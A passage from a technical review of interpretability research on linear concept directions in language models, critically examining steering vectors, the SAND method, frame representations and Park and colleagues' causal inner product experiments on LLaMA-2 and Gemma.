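Errors in the estimates also pull the measured cosines between concepts toward zero, which can make the concepts look more separate than they are. If two directions had a true cosine of 0.5 and were estimated from 11 and 63 such pairs with independent errors, the measured cosine would be about 0.5 × 0.72 × 0.93 ≈ 0.34.

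If the steps cancel exactly, their average is zero and has no direction. Kulkarni recommends checking the length of the average of the unit vectors, which is 1 if they all agree and 0 if they cancel. But the average of n unrelated unit vectors in a high-dimensional space still has a length of about 1/√n, or 0.30 for 11 pairs. Each vector also has a cosine of about 1/√n with the average, because the average includes that vector. A fair test of whether a pair fits a concept therefore has to leave that pair out of the estimate, as Park and colleagues do.

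Researchers use the same kind of average on activations. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues studied 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2. For each behaviour, they averaged the differences between activations for answers that matched it and answers that did not. The resulting vectors steered the model in the intended direction on average, but about a third of the test examples moved the wrong way, with a range of 3% to 50% across behaviours. Steering worked better for behaviours whose individual differences pointed in similar directions.

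Braun (2026, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*) also examined how many pairs it takes to get a stable average. For most of the 36 behaviours, the average of 150 differences had a cosine above 0.95 with the average of all 500. The smaller sets came from the larger one, which inflates the agreement, but if the differences were unrelated to each other, this overlap would give a cosine of only √(150/500) ≈ 0.55.

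A stable average can still be a poor steering vector. When Braun put an instruction for or against the behaviour before each question and recorded the activations just before the answer, ten pairs were usually enough for a cosine above 0.95. These vectors steered no better overall than the others. One likely reason is that every pair contained the effect of the same instructions, and averaging does not remove that effect.

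### SAND: a concept without word pairs

Nguyen and Leng turn averaging activations into a statistical method called SAND (Sum of Activation-based Normalized Differences). They define a binary concept as a unit vector μ in an idealised "canonical" space. A matrix Ψ converts activations into vectors in that space.

To estimate μ, one writes pairs of prompts that contrast in the concept, such as a question with a true answer and the same question with a false one. Subtracting the activation for the negative prompt from the activation for the positive prompt gives a difference δᵢ for each pair. Converting it and scaling it to length 1 gives a point on the sphere,

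uᵢ = Ψδᵢ / ‖Ψδᵢ‖,

where the double bars denote ordinary length.

Nguyen and Leng assume that these points follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the normal distribution for directions. Its density is

f(u) = c(κ) exp(κ μ·u).

The density is highest at μ and falls as the angle from μ grows. The number κ sets how concentrated it is, with κ = 0 giving a uniform distribution. The constant that makes the total probability 1 is

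c(κ) = κ^(d/2 − 1) / [(2π)^(d/2) I_(d/2 − 1)(κ)],

where I is a standard function called the modified Bessel function.

The same κ concentrates u much less tightly around μ in higher dimensions. With κ = 10, the average cosine between u and μ is 0.90 in three dimensions but only about 0.002 in 4,096, because almost all unit vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to μ. An average cosine of 0.3 in 4,096 dimensions requires a κ of about 1,350.

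The maximum-likelihood estimate is the μ that makes the observed points most probable. For n independent points, the logarithm of their joint density is

n log c(κ) + κ μ·(u₁ + … + uₙ).

Only the second term depends on μ. The dot product of a fixed vector with a unit vector is largest when the two point the same way, so the estimate is

μ̂ = (u₁ + … + uₙ) / ‖u₁ + … + uₙ‖.

One never has to calculate κ or the Bessel function. Converting μ̂ back with Ψ⁻¹ gives a direction for the activations,

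Σ δᵢ / ‖Ψδᵢ‖,

up to a positive factor. The matrix has cancelled out of the numerators and now affects only the weight of each difference.

Nguyen and Leng try two choices of Ψ. The Euclidean version, SAND-e, uses the identity matrix. The whitened version, SAND-w, uses the square root of Cov(γ), as in the causal geometry of context vectors.

| Method | Weight of a difference δ |
| --- | --- |
| Plain mean difference | 1 |
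| SAND-e | 1/√(δ·δ) |
| SAND-w | 1/√(δ·Cov(γ)δ) |

The weights matter when one long difference points in the wrong direction. In the four-word model, the correct steering direction for gender is (1, −1). Suppose three prompt pairs give the differences (1, −1), (1, −1) and (4, 0). The plain mean is off by 27 degrees, SAND-e by 15 and SAND-w by 9. If the long difference were the accurate one, reducing its weight would make the estimate worse.

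Whitening has a much smaller effect in SAND than in Park and colleagues' method. They multiply an unembedding direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹, which changes the direction. SAND starts from activations, so it has no unembedding vector to convert, and whitening only changes how much each pair counts. If all the activation differences are parallel, SAND gives the same direction with or without whitening.

Since the prompts can be of any length, the method does not need single-token pairs and can handle concepts such as truthfulness. But the definition also drops the requirement that the pairs differ only in the concept. One of the six examples that Nguyen and Leng use for truthfulness contrasts the full sentence "Human life expectancy in the United States is 78 years" with the fragment "125 years". These differ in length and style as well as truth. The von Mises–Fisher model treats deviations from μ as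 equally likely in all perpendicular directions, so it cannot detect a bias that the pairs share.

### Monitoring and steering with SAND

Nguyen and Leng first compared the directions in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of LLaMA-2. They used the six pairs for truthfulness and 20 to 1,000 pairs of scenarios for utility, with one scenario in each pair more pleasant or beneficial than the other. The plain mean difference, SAND-e and SAND-w gave closely aligned directions, especially from the middle layers onward. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axis along which data vary most, gave a clearly different direction.

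They suggest that SAND-e resembles the plain mean because activations cluster in a narrow cone. For SAND-w, they point out that these models' word vectors are spread out by similar amounts in most directions, so whitening rescales all differences by similar factors.

Much of the agreement arises because all three methods add up the same differences with positive weights. If the lengths of the differences have a standard deviation of 30% of their mean and are unrelated to their directions, the plain and normalised sums have a cosine of about 0.96 even when the differences share no common direction. The close alignment is therefore not evidence that the von Mises–Fisher model fits.

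For monitoring, Nguyen and Leng used SAND instead of the usual PCA to find the concept direction in Linear Artificial Tomography, an existing method that uses the direction to score a model's activations and pick the answer to a multiple-choice question. They tested models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, with 15 runs on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, and 10 runs on the other sets. They took the PCA scores from earlier work and also reran PCA themselves. The table gives the average accuracy over the three model sizes, except for RACE, where it covers only the smallest.

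| Questions | Prompting alone | PCA, earlier work | PCA, run again | SAND |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | 47.2% | 60.7% | 60.5% | 62.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 48.4% | 59.2% | 60.0% | 64.2% |
| CommonSenseQA | 67.9% | 68.7% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 84.6% | 86.4% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 59.9% | 65.7% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| RACE | 46.2% | 45.9% | 47.9% | 49.9% |

The prompting baseline is the better of two zero-shot prompts for TruthfulQA and uses worked examples for the other sets. Reading the activations beat prompting by a wide margin on some sets, but PCA alone achieved most of that gain. SAND's advantage over the new PCA runs on TruthfulQA was small and consistent, between 1.7 and 1.9 points at each model size. The largest published gap between SAND and PCA, 9 points for the 70-billion-parameter model on OpenBookQA, falls to 5.1 points (less than two standard errors)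 against the new run. On CommonSenseQA there was practically no difference.

These results don't show that whitening helped. Nguyen and Leng report one SAND score for each test instead of separate scores for the two versions, whose directions were nearly the same anyway. They also leave the plain mean difference out of the accuracy comparison, so the improvement over PCA may come entirely from averaging the differences, not from normalising them.

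The steering test used male⇒female, lowercase⇒uppercase and French⇒Spanish in the 7-billion-parameter base model. Nguyen and Leng fed the model single words, each followed by a space, from Park and colleagues' lists and computed directions from the last-layer activations. They then added each direction, scaled to a length of 10, to the context vectors of 15 texts such as "Long live the", and measured the log odds of "queen" over "king" and of "King" over "king".

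With SAND, the gender direction favoured "queen", the uppercase direction favoured "King", and the French⇒Spanish direction had little effect. With PCA, the first two directions shifted the odds away from the intended word, and the third favoured "King". The sign of a PCA direction is arbitrary, so reversing it might have corrected the first two, but the French⇒Spanish direction would still have affected capitalization. The test included neither the plain mean difference nor the steering vector Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W. It also used only concepts that have word pairs, so it does not show that SAND can steer the broader concepts for which Nguyen and Leng designed it.

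### Words made of several tokens

SAND avoids the single-token restriction by working with activations. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) keeps the word vectors and extends the idea of a direction. The paper estimates that for most models, single tokens make up less than 1% of the entries in the Open Multilingual WordNet, a dictionary that groups words from many languages by meaning.

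Valois and colleagues represent a word by the ordered list of its token vectors. They call this list a frame if the vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. Averaging the vectors instead would lose their order. For example, Gemma 2 splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish word "mitad" ("half") into "mit" and "ad", so both words would have the same average.

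To compare two frames, they match the tokens by position. For words with k and l token vectors, all scaled to length 1, the correlation is

(a₁·Mb₁ + a₂·Mb₂ + …) / √(kl),

where M is the inverse covariance matrix from the causal inner product and the sum stops at the end of the shorter word. For two single tokens, this is the causal cosine.

The formula can give misleadingly high scores when words start with the same token. If a tokeniser splits "meatless" into "meat" and "less", the correlation of "meatless" with "meat" is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 whatever the vector for "less" is, even though "less" reverses the meaning.

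A concept such as "woman" is the frame, or list of vectors, closest on average to the frames of all the words for it. A contrast such as man⇒woman is the frame closest to the difference between the two concept frames. This extends the mean difference from single vectors to frames. WordNet has enough words to do this for more than 100,000 concepts.

Valois and colleagues tested the idea on the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3 families. More than 99% of words had linearly independent token vectors. This only weakly supports the hypothesis, because a few vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always independent, as Valois and colleagues partly acknowledge. Words also projected positively onto the frames of their own concepts, while random frames had projections near zero. But each concept frame is an average of its own words, so those words would project positively onto it even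 if they were unrelated. For five unrelated single-token words, the expected cosine with their average is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45.

They also used the frames to guide text generation. At each step, the procedure chooses, from the few most likely next tokens, the one whose activations correlate best with the chosen concept. When asked what women can be, Llama 3.1 listed mothers, wives, sisters and daughters. With guidance toward male and away from woman, it wrote about women who had led nations, companies and organisations.

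In a larger test with at least 1,000 prompts per language, unguided text from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 drifted toward the "man" side of man⇒woman. Guidance countered this drift, and allowing more candidate tokens strengthened the effect, but too many made the text incoherent. The effect was larger in Hindi and Thai than in the other six languages. Success was measured by the same correlation that the procedure maximises at every step, so the rise in correlation shows that the selection worked but not how far the meaning of the text changed.

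## What the tests on LLaMA-2 and Gemma found

Park and colleagues tested the covariance formula on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. They checked whether the word pairs for a concept share a direction and whether separable concepts are perpendicular. They also used the directions to tell French text from Spanish and to steer the model from "king" to "queen". In the 2024 version of the paper, they also compared angles under the ordinary and causal inner products in Gemma-2B, a small model from Google.

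The tests cover 27 concepts, each with its own list of word pairs. The table gives one pair from each list and, in brackets, the number of pairs in the list.

| Kind of concept | Example pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Verb forms | accept⇒accepts (32), add⇒adding (31), accept⇒accepted (47), adding⇒adds (27), adding⇒added (34), adds⇒added (29) |
| Words made from verbs | accept⇒acceptable (6), begin⇒beginner (14), compile⇒compilation (8), agree⇒agreement (11) |
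| Adjectives | able⇒unable (5), according⇒accordingly (18), brief⇒long (20), bad⇒worse (19), bad⇒worst (9) |
| Other changes of form | he⇒his (4), always⇒Always (34), album⇒albums (63) |
| Meaning and frequency | ant⇒black (21), bus⇒seats (13), Austria⇒Vienna (15), actor⇒actress (11), bad⇒terrible (32) |
| Languages | April⇒avril (46), ami⇒Freund (35), année⇒año (35), Arbeit⇒trabajo (22) |

Eighteen of the lists come from BATS. ChatGPT-4 generated eight more, including all four translation lists, and the list of capitals comes from an earlier project on vector arithmetic. Park and colleagues dropped every pair in which LLaMA-2 splits a word into several tokens, which is one reason some lists are so short.

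### Steps within the word pairs

For each pair, Park and colleagues estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs in the list, then used the causal inner product to measure how far the left-out pair's difference extends along that direction. They compared the results with those for 100,000 differences between randomly chosen tokens. Their slides for a December 2023 workshop give country⇒capital as an example, with "Paris" minus "France" as the difference for a real pair and "chairs" minus "happy" as the difference for a random one.

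For 26 of the 27 concepts, the differences between words in real pairs extended clearly further along the concept direction than the differences in random pairs. The exception was thing⇒part, which includes pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

The paper does not convert the projections into angles, but a short calculation gives a rough idea of how parallel the steps are. Under the causal inner product, the word vectors have a variance of 1 along every direction of length 1. The difference between two random tokens therefore has a variance of 2 along the concept's direction, or a standard deviation of 1.41. A projection of 20 would be about 14 standard deviations from zero, far outside the random range.

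But the steps are also very long. The variance over 4,096 perpendicular directions adds up to an average squared length of 8,192, so a typical step between random tokens has a length of about 90. The labels on the published histograms go no higher than 20 for any concept except thing⇒color. A real pair with a step of length 90 and a projection of 20 would have a cosine of only 0.22 with the concept's direction, an angle of 77 degrees. Most of each step is probably perpendicular to the direction that the pairs share.

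The test is also weaker evidence about individual pairs than it may seem. The average step from country to capital is the average capital minus the average country, so it doesn't matter which capital goes with which country. If the direction is estimated from half of the list and tested on the other half, matching France with Tokyo, Japan with Cairo and Egypt with Paris would give exactly the same average projection as the correct matching. A high average shows that capitals as a group differ consistently from countries as a group. Showing that correct pairs are more nearly parallel than mismatched ones would require comparing the two, but Park and colleagues compared the correct pairs with random tokens.

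Thing⇒color may have passed for an even simpler reason. English has only about a dozen basic colour words, so its 21 pairs of things and colours almost certainly repeat some. Leaving out the pair "ant" and "black" doesn't remove "black" from the estimate if another black thing is on the list.

This effect can be large. Suppose the 20 remaining pairs use four colours five times each, the left-out pair has one of those colours, and all the word vectors are unrelated and of typical length. The left-out step would still have a projection of about 29, or 20 standard deviations of the random pairs. Thing⇒color is also the only concept whose histogram has labels up to 40. The thing⇒color result is therefore poor evidence that a step from "ant" to "black" resembles one from "blood" to "red".

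The failure of thing⇒part fits the same reading. Capitals, past tenses and plurals each form a recognisable group of words, but parts do not, since a seat is a part of a bus and also a thing with parts of its own. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists thing⇒part as the one relation that the LLaMA-2 study looked for and did not observe.

### Angles between the 27 concepts

Park and colleagues then computed the causal inner product for all 351 pairs of the 27 directions and plotted the absolute values as a heatmap. Most were close to zero, including the value for male⇒female and English⇒French. The larger values formed blocks. One block contains concepts that involve verbs, and another contains the languages.

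Unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so the many values near zero are roughly what chance would produce. The blocks are more informative because they would not arise by chance.

Some larger values lie outside the blocks. Lower⇒upper, the concept of capitalisation, had a clearly non-zero product with every language concept except French⇒Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest this is because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, while English and German each have their own.

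A more direct cause seems to be that the example word lists change capitalisation along with language. "April" loses its capital when it becomes "avril", "ami" gains one when it becomes "Freund", and "Arbeit" loses one when it becomes "trabajo", though "année" and "año" are both lower-case. Averaging keeps any change that many pairs share. This would explain the non-zero values, but they still depart from the definition of a causal inner product. Language and capitalisation are separable, since "king", "King", "roi" and "Roi" are all possible, so their directions should be perpendicular.

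For comparison, the 2023 version of the paper also has a heatmap for an arbitrary inner product, M = AᵀA, where the entries of A are the absolute values of random numbers from a normal distribution. This inner product gave no sensible structure, but it is an easy baseline to beat because all the entries of A are positive and average about 0.8. Multiplying any vector by A mostly gives the sum of the vector's entries, repeated 4,096 times with some noise, so almost all vectors end up near the same line. If two unrelated directions each have entries that add up to 1, which is a typical size, their cosine under this inner product is about 0.64. The comparison shows that a badly lopsided inner product hides the structure, but not that the structure is specific to the inverse covariance matrix.

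### Repeated words in the blocks

The four language concepts have languages in common, so their lists may also have words in common. Two steps that share a word have a cosine of about 0.5 or −0.5 even if all the words are unrelated, and part of this effect survives averaging. For lists of n₁ and n₂ pairs with m shared words, the average steps have an expected cosine of

m / (2√(n₁n₂)),

with a minus sign if the shared words end the steps of one list and start those of the other.

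Park and colleagues do not correct for this. They print only one example per list, so the shared words cannot be counted, but the lengths of the lists set an upper limit on their number. The limits below are calculated from those lengths and are not results from the paper.

| Concepts | Language in common | Most words they can share | Largest cosine from shared words alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
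| English⇒French, French⇒German | French | 35 | 0.44 |
| English⇒French, French⇒Spanish | French | 35 | 0.44 |
| French⇒German, French⇒Spanish | French | 35 | 0.50 |
| French⇒German, German⇒Spanish | German | 22 | 0.40 |
| French⇒Spanish, German⇒Spanish | Spanish | 22 | 0.40 |
| English⇒French, German⇒Spanish | none | 0 | 0 |

(The last column ignores signs, as the heatmap does.)

Park and colleagues report that English⇒French had a high causal inner product with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish but was nearly perpendicular to German⇒Spanish. In the workshop slides, they present the large product of English⇒French and French⇒Spanish as a main result, next to the near-zero product of male⇒female and English⇒French. The same pattern appears in the table without any assumption about what the words mean. Even ten shared French words would give English⇒French and French⇒German a cosine with an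 absolute value of about 0.12, nearly eight times the standard deviation expected by chance.

Results under the ordinary inner product are some evidence against this explanation. Shared words should raise ordinary cosines too, yet English⇒French had low ordinary inner products with the other language concepts. But whitening enlarges the directions in which word vectors vary little, and those directions may contain much of what distinguishes one word from another. If so, shared words could matter more under the causal inner product than under the ordinary one.

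Using lists with no words in common would separate the two effects. If the cosine between English⇒French and French⇒German stayed large in magnitude with different French words in each list, French words would have something in common as a group. This would be a modest finding about the model, because any two differences that share an endpoint tend to have a cosine of about 0.5 in magnitude, whether the endpoints are single words or the average positions of whole languages.

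The verb block has the same problem, and the example pairs show the overlap. "Adding" appears in the examples for three concepts, "accept" in three, and "adds" and "added" in two each. The six verb-form concepts are the six possible steps between four forms, such as "add", "adds", "adding" and "added". If the four forms were unrelated points, all the same distance apart, they would make a regular tetrahedron. Of the 15 pairs of steps, 12 would share a corner and have a cosine with an absolute value of 0.5. The other three, such as add⇒adds and adding⇒added, would be perpendicular. High values in the verb block are therefore not evidence that the model represents these six concepts as related, beyond the fact that people defined them with the same words.

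### What a cosine of zero shows

A causal inner product has to make separable concepts perpendicular. The definition also allows concepts that are not separable to be perpendicular, so a cosine of zero does not show that two concepts are separable.

Many of the near-zero values come from pairs of concepts that are not separable. In the 2023 version of the paper, verb tense and noun number are not separable. By the same reasoning, none of the ten verb concepts is separable from any of the eleven that apply only to nouns, pronouns or adjectives, which accounts for 110 of the 351 pairs. If their cosines are near zero, that neither confirms nor contradicts the theory.

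Park and colleagues expected cosines near zero for separable concepts and large cosines for "causally related" ones, but the definition of separability does not mention causally related concepts. Their results would be easier to judge if they had first sorted the 351 concept pairs by whether the theory requires a zero, and then compared the average cosine in each group. Instead, they interpret the heatmap by eye and give no such averages.

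They also checked the assumption about random words, which leads to the covariance formula. For each of the 32,000 tokens, they computed how much steering toward female and steering toward French would each change its score. The two changes were uncorrelated across the vocabulary, but the changes for verb⇒3pSg ("accept" to "accepts") and verb⇒Ving ("add" to "adding") were correlated.

This looks like separate evidence, but it follows from the heatmap. The steering vectors in the check are λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W and λ̄_Z = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z. The covariance between the score changes they cause is

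λ̄_W·Cov(γ)λ̄_Z = γ̄_W·Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z = ⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩.

Each of the two score changes has a variance of 1, so this number is also their correlation, and it equals the causal cosine of the two concepts. Because the heatmap value for male⇒female and English⇒French is near zero, the correlation must be near zero too.

The scatter plots contain some further information, since two uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. In the 2023 version, Park and colleagues assumed full independence and judged from the plot that it held for gender and language. The derivation needs only zero correlation, though. An independent test of zero correlation would need steering vectors that do not come from the formula, such as averaged differences between contexts.

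### Ordinary angles in LLaMA-2 and Gemma

If the word vectors had the same variance in every direction, the covariance matrix would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and causal and ordinary cosines would be equal. LLaMA-2 seems fairly close to this case. Park and colleagues were surprised to find that most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product as well. They suggest that the way training starts, or some side effect of training, favours evenly spread word vectors.

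*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* reports a similar result for the same 27 concepts, using ordinary cosines between the steps of individual pairs rather than between averaged steps. Steps for the same concept were partly aligned, and steps for different concepts were almost perpendicular. So the broad pattern in LLaMA-2 does not depend on the causal inner product.

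Park and colleagues point to two differences in favour of the causal inner product. The concept frequent⇒infrequent, which has pairs such as "bad" and "terrible", had high ordinary inner products with many separable concepts, but the causal ones were much smaller. English⇒French had higher causal than ordinary inner products with two other language concepts, which shared words may partly explain.

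An invented example shows how whitening could produce the first difference. Suppose the third entry of each word vector is frequency, with a standard deviation of 3, and the other entries have a standard deviation of 1. If two unrelated concepts both happen to have rarer words on the second side of their pairs, their steps might be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The ordinary cosine is 0.5. Whitening divides the third entry by 3, which gives the accidental difference in frequency much less weight, and the cosine drops to 0.1.

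The two inner products differed much more clearly in Gemma-2B than in LLaMA-2. The heatmap did not reflect the concepts' meanings under the ordinary dot product, but separable concepts were again nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. This is the paper's best evidence for using the causal inner product, because the ordinary dot product was almost sufficient in LLaMA-2.

Park and colleagues think the reason may be that Gemma uses the same table of vectors to read tokens and to predict them, which makes the origin of the space meaningful. This can only be part of the explanation, because moving the origin does not change the angle between two difference vectors. If the shared table is responsible, it must also affect how the vectors are spread out.

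On Gemma, whitening removes large cosines that have no obvious meaning. It is less clear how much we can learn about concepts from this, because whitening can also make random directions nearly perpendicular. The evidence would be stronger if the causal inner product kept large cosines between related concepts whose lists share no words.

### French and Spanish text

The third test uses a direction as a probe. Park and colleagues took 218 passages from French Wikipedia and 214 from Spanish Wikipedia, all of random length and each ending just before a word from a bilingual dictionary, such as "musique" or "música". They ran LLaMA-2 on each passage and computed the dot product of the context vector with the French⇒Spanish direction. The measurement theorem predicts negative values before French words and positive values before Spanish ones.

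The values matched the predictions. The male⇒female direction, used in the same way, did not distinguish the two languages. Neither direction had been fitted to labelled passages, and the passages were not translations of each other, so they also differed in topic.

However, any model that can write both languages would probably produce this result. The French⇒Spanish direction is the average of 35 Spanish word vectors minus the average of 35 French ones, rescaled. Its dot product with a context vector is therefore proportional to the average score of those Spanish words minus the average score of the French words. The dot product is positive whenever the model scores the Spanish words higher on average, which a competent model will usually do in Spanish text, even if the differences between the individual French word vectors and their Spanish translations point in many directions.

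Comparing the pairs separately would test linearity more closely. If the steps from "année" to "año" and from "ami" to "amigo" were parallel, the log odds of the two pairs would rise and fall in proportion across passages. Averaging the 35 pairs before comparing passages makes this impossible to check.

### Steering from "king" to "queen"

In the last test, Park and colleagues turned the word-side directions into steering vectors with the formula λ̄_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W. They asked ChatGPT-4 for texts that should continue with "king", such as "Long live the" and "Arthur was a legendary", and kept 15 for which "king" was LLaMA-2's most likely next word. They then added αλ̄_W to the context vector, with α between 0 and 0.4.

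The tests measured the log odds of "queen" over "king" and of "King" over "king". Steering toward female raised the first and left the second almost unchanged. The lower⇒upper vector raised the second and left the first almost unchanged, and the French⇒Spanish vector had little effect on either. The intervention theorem predicts these results.

They also listed the five most likely next tokens as the steering toward female grew stronger. The table gives the rank of each token after "Long live the", with a dash where it was not in the top five.

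| Token | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| king | 1 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| King | 2 | 4 | – | – | – |
| queen | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Queen | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| lady | – | – | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| woman | – | – | – | 4 | 4 |
| women | – | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| (a space) | 5 | 5 | 3 | – | – |

The words change from male to female and remain plausible. "Lady" and "woman" appear although the test was about "queen", so the vector affects more than one word pair.

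### Why fifteen contexts do not make fifteen tests

By the same algebra as in the intervention theorem, adding αλ̄_W to a context vector changes the log odds of "queen" over "king" by

αλ̄_W·[γ(queen) − γ(king)].

This expression does not contain the context vector λ, so a given steering vector and α must shift the log odds by exactly the same amount in every context, including the 15 tested. The published plot shows each context as an arrow from its starting log odds to its final ones, so all the arrows within a panel must be parallel and equally long. The 15 arrows therefore repeat one measurement rather than confirming the result 15 times.

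Park and colleagues repeated the test with the steering vectors of all 27 concepts. With two log odds for each concept, this gives 54 separate numbers, rather than the 810 from counting every context.

The shift is also linear in α by algebra alone. The size and sign of each shift are empirical, because they depend on the word vectors that LLaMA-2 learned. The starting points are also empirical. They depend on the model's predictions for each text, and they determine the α at which "queen" overtakes "king". This happens by α = 0.1 for "Long live the", between 0.1 and 0.2 for "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", and between 0.2 and 0.3 for "The prince matured and eventually became the".

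Since λ̄_W is Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, the shift per unit of α is the causal inner product of the concept's direction with the vector from "king" to "queen". This is the same kind of projection as in the test with left-out pairs. Computing it requires only the table of word vectors, without running the model.

This time, Park and colleagues used the direction estimated from the whole list. "King" and "queen" are probably among the 11 pairs for male⇒female, since they are the paper's standard example of the concept. If so, the step from "king" to "queen" helped determine the direction it was used to test. Even if the 11 steps had nothing in common and were all of typical length, this step would still have a projection of about 90/√11 ≈ 27, and steering with α = 0.4 would raise the log odds of "queen" over "king" by about 11. The rise is therefore weak evidence for a general gender direction. Leaving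 this pair out of the estimate would have made the evidence much stronger.

The nearly unchanged log odds of "King" over "king" are stronger evidence. If the vectors for "king", "queen" and "King" were unrelated, including the pair "king" and "queen" in the estimate of the gender direction would make steering lower "king" but not "King". The log odds of "King" over "king" would then rise half as much as those of "queen" over "king". Since they hardly changed, steering must have lowered "King" about as much as "king". This requires the vectors for "king" and "King" to have something in common that the gender direction captures.

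The results for the female words fit the theory less well. In the table for "Long live the", "Queen" ranks above "queen" at α = 0 and α = 0.1 but below it from α = 0.2 onwards. Under the intervention theorem, steering by gender should leave the log odds between these two words constant, so their order should not change. The ranks don't show how large the shift was, but steering evidently raised the odds of "queen" relative to "Queen". This could happen if the list for male⇒female contains only the lower-case word. The published plots do not show this effect, because they measure capitalisation only with "king" and "King".

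### From log odds to text

A fixed shift in log odds can have very different effects on probability. If "king" and "queen" were the only options, a shift of 4 could raise "queen" from 12% to 88% or from 0.03% to 1.6%. Other tokens can also gain more than either word, as "crown" did in the invented model.

For the text about the prince, the most likely token at α = 0.2 was "em", rather than "king" or "queen". Park and colleagues explain "em" as the start of words such as "emperor". It could equally be the start of "empress", so the token does not show whether the steering worked.

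For the prompt "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely token at α = 0.2 was "her", which Park and colleagues count among the words that reflect the female concept. But "her" already ranked fourth before any steering. A pronoun makes no sense after "usually a", so the token was probably the first piece of "hereditary". The model has one vector for both uses, so steering toward female raised the token's score even though it ranked high for a different reason. At α = 0.3 and 0.4, "woman" came first and "queen" second, which is closer to the intended result.

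Each of these interventions changes the last vector before the softmax, with no further processing by the network, and affects only one next token. A successful result therefore shows that the word vectors are arranged so that a formula can raise some scores relative to others. It gives no evidence that earlier layers use the same directions to compute whether a text is about a man or a woman.

The test also does not show how much the causal inner product contributed. Park and colleagues do not report the effect of adding the word-side direction γ̄_W itself, without multiplying it by Cov(γ)⁻¹. In LLaMA-2, where ordinary and causal angles are often similar, this simpler vector might have worked nearly as well. Gemma-2B would have been a better model for comparing the two vectors, but the paper reports only angles for it.

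## Concepts with subtypes, and the control with nonsense categories

Male⇒female has word pairs such as "king" and "queen", but "animal" has none, because no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to such concepts by replacing word pairs with word lists. It also derives how the vector for a concept should relate to the vectors for its subtypes, such as "animal" to "mammal" and "mammal" to "dog".

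### From pairs of words to lists of words

Each attribute w, such as being an animal, has a list Y(w) of all the tokens that have it. An attribute is subordinate to another if its list is part of the other's list, as the mammal list is part of the animal list. A contrast can also be subordinate to an attribute, as dog⇒cat is to "mammal", because both dogs and cats are mammals.

The theory uses whitened coordinates, in which the causal inner product becomes the ordinary dot product and one vector can both measure a concept and steer toward it. The whitened vector of a word y is

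g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) [γ(y) − γ̄],

where γ̄ is the average word vector.

As before, adding a concept's vector to a context vector must make the concept more likely without affecting any separable concept. Park and colleagues add that it must not affect subordinate concepts either. If steering toward "animal" also shifted the output from birds to mammals, the vector would represent a mixture of the two concepts.

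### Why the vector has a length

Let ℓ_w be the vector for "animal". Adding it to a context vector changes the log odds of "dog" over "eagle" by ℓ_w·[g(dog) − g(eagle)]. This contrast is subordinate to "animal", so the change must be zero, which means g(dog) and g(eagle) have the same inner product with ℓ_w. By the same argument, the vectors for any two animal words have the same inner product with ℓ_w, and so do the vectors for any two non-animal words.

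For steering to make animal words more likely, the product must be larger for them than for other words. Moving the origin of the word vectors doesn't change the model's predictions, so we can choose an origin that makes the product zero for every other word.

All animal words then lie on a flat surface perpendicular to ℓ_w. Park and colleagues make ℓ_w just long enough to reach this surface from the origin, which gives

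ℓ_w·g(y) = ‖ℓ_w‖² for animals, and 0 for all other words.

The directions from word pairs had no natural length. Adding and subtracting concept vectors makes sense once they have lengths, and the vector ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal steers the model from mammals to birds.

In an invented model with three dimensions, ℓ_animal = (2, 0, 0) and ℓ_mammal = (2, 2, 0) meet these conditions:

| Word | Vector | Score change from adding ℓ_animal | Score change from adding ℓ_mammal |
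| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | (2, 2, 1) | 4 | 8 |
| cat | (2, 2, −1) | 4 | 8 |
| eagle | (2, −2, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| table | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Here, steering raises the score of every word on the list equally and leaves all other scores unchanged, so it cannot send most of the probability to an unrelated word such as "crown", as a steering vector for word pairs could. Park and colleagues expect real models to meet these conditions only approximately, with the products scattered around the two values and a spread that is small compared with the gap between them.

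### The right angle between a type and its subtype

The main prediction is that the vector for a type is perpendicular to the step from that type to any of its subtypes:

ℓ_animal·(ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

In the invented model, the step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 2, 0), which is perpendicular to (2, 0, 0).

The proof is short if ℓ_mammal is an average of the vectors of mammal words, with any weights that add up to 1. Every mammal word is also an animal word, so its product with ℓ_animal is ‖ℓ_animal‖². An average of such words has the same product. Therefore

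ℓ_animal·ℓ_mammal = ‖ℓ_animal‖²,

and subtracting ‖ℓ_animal‖² from both sides gives the result.

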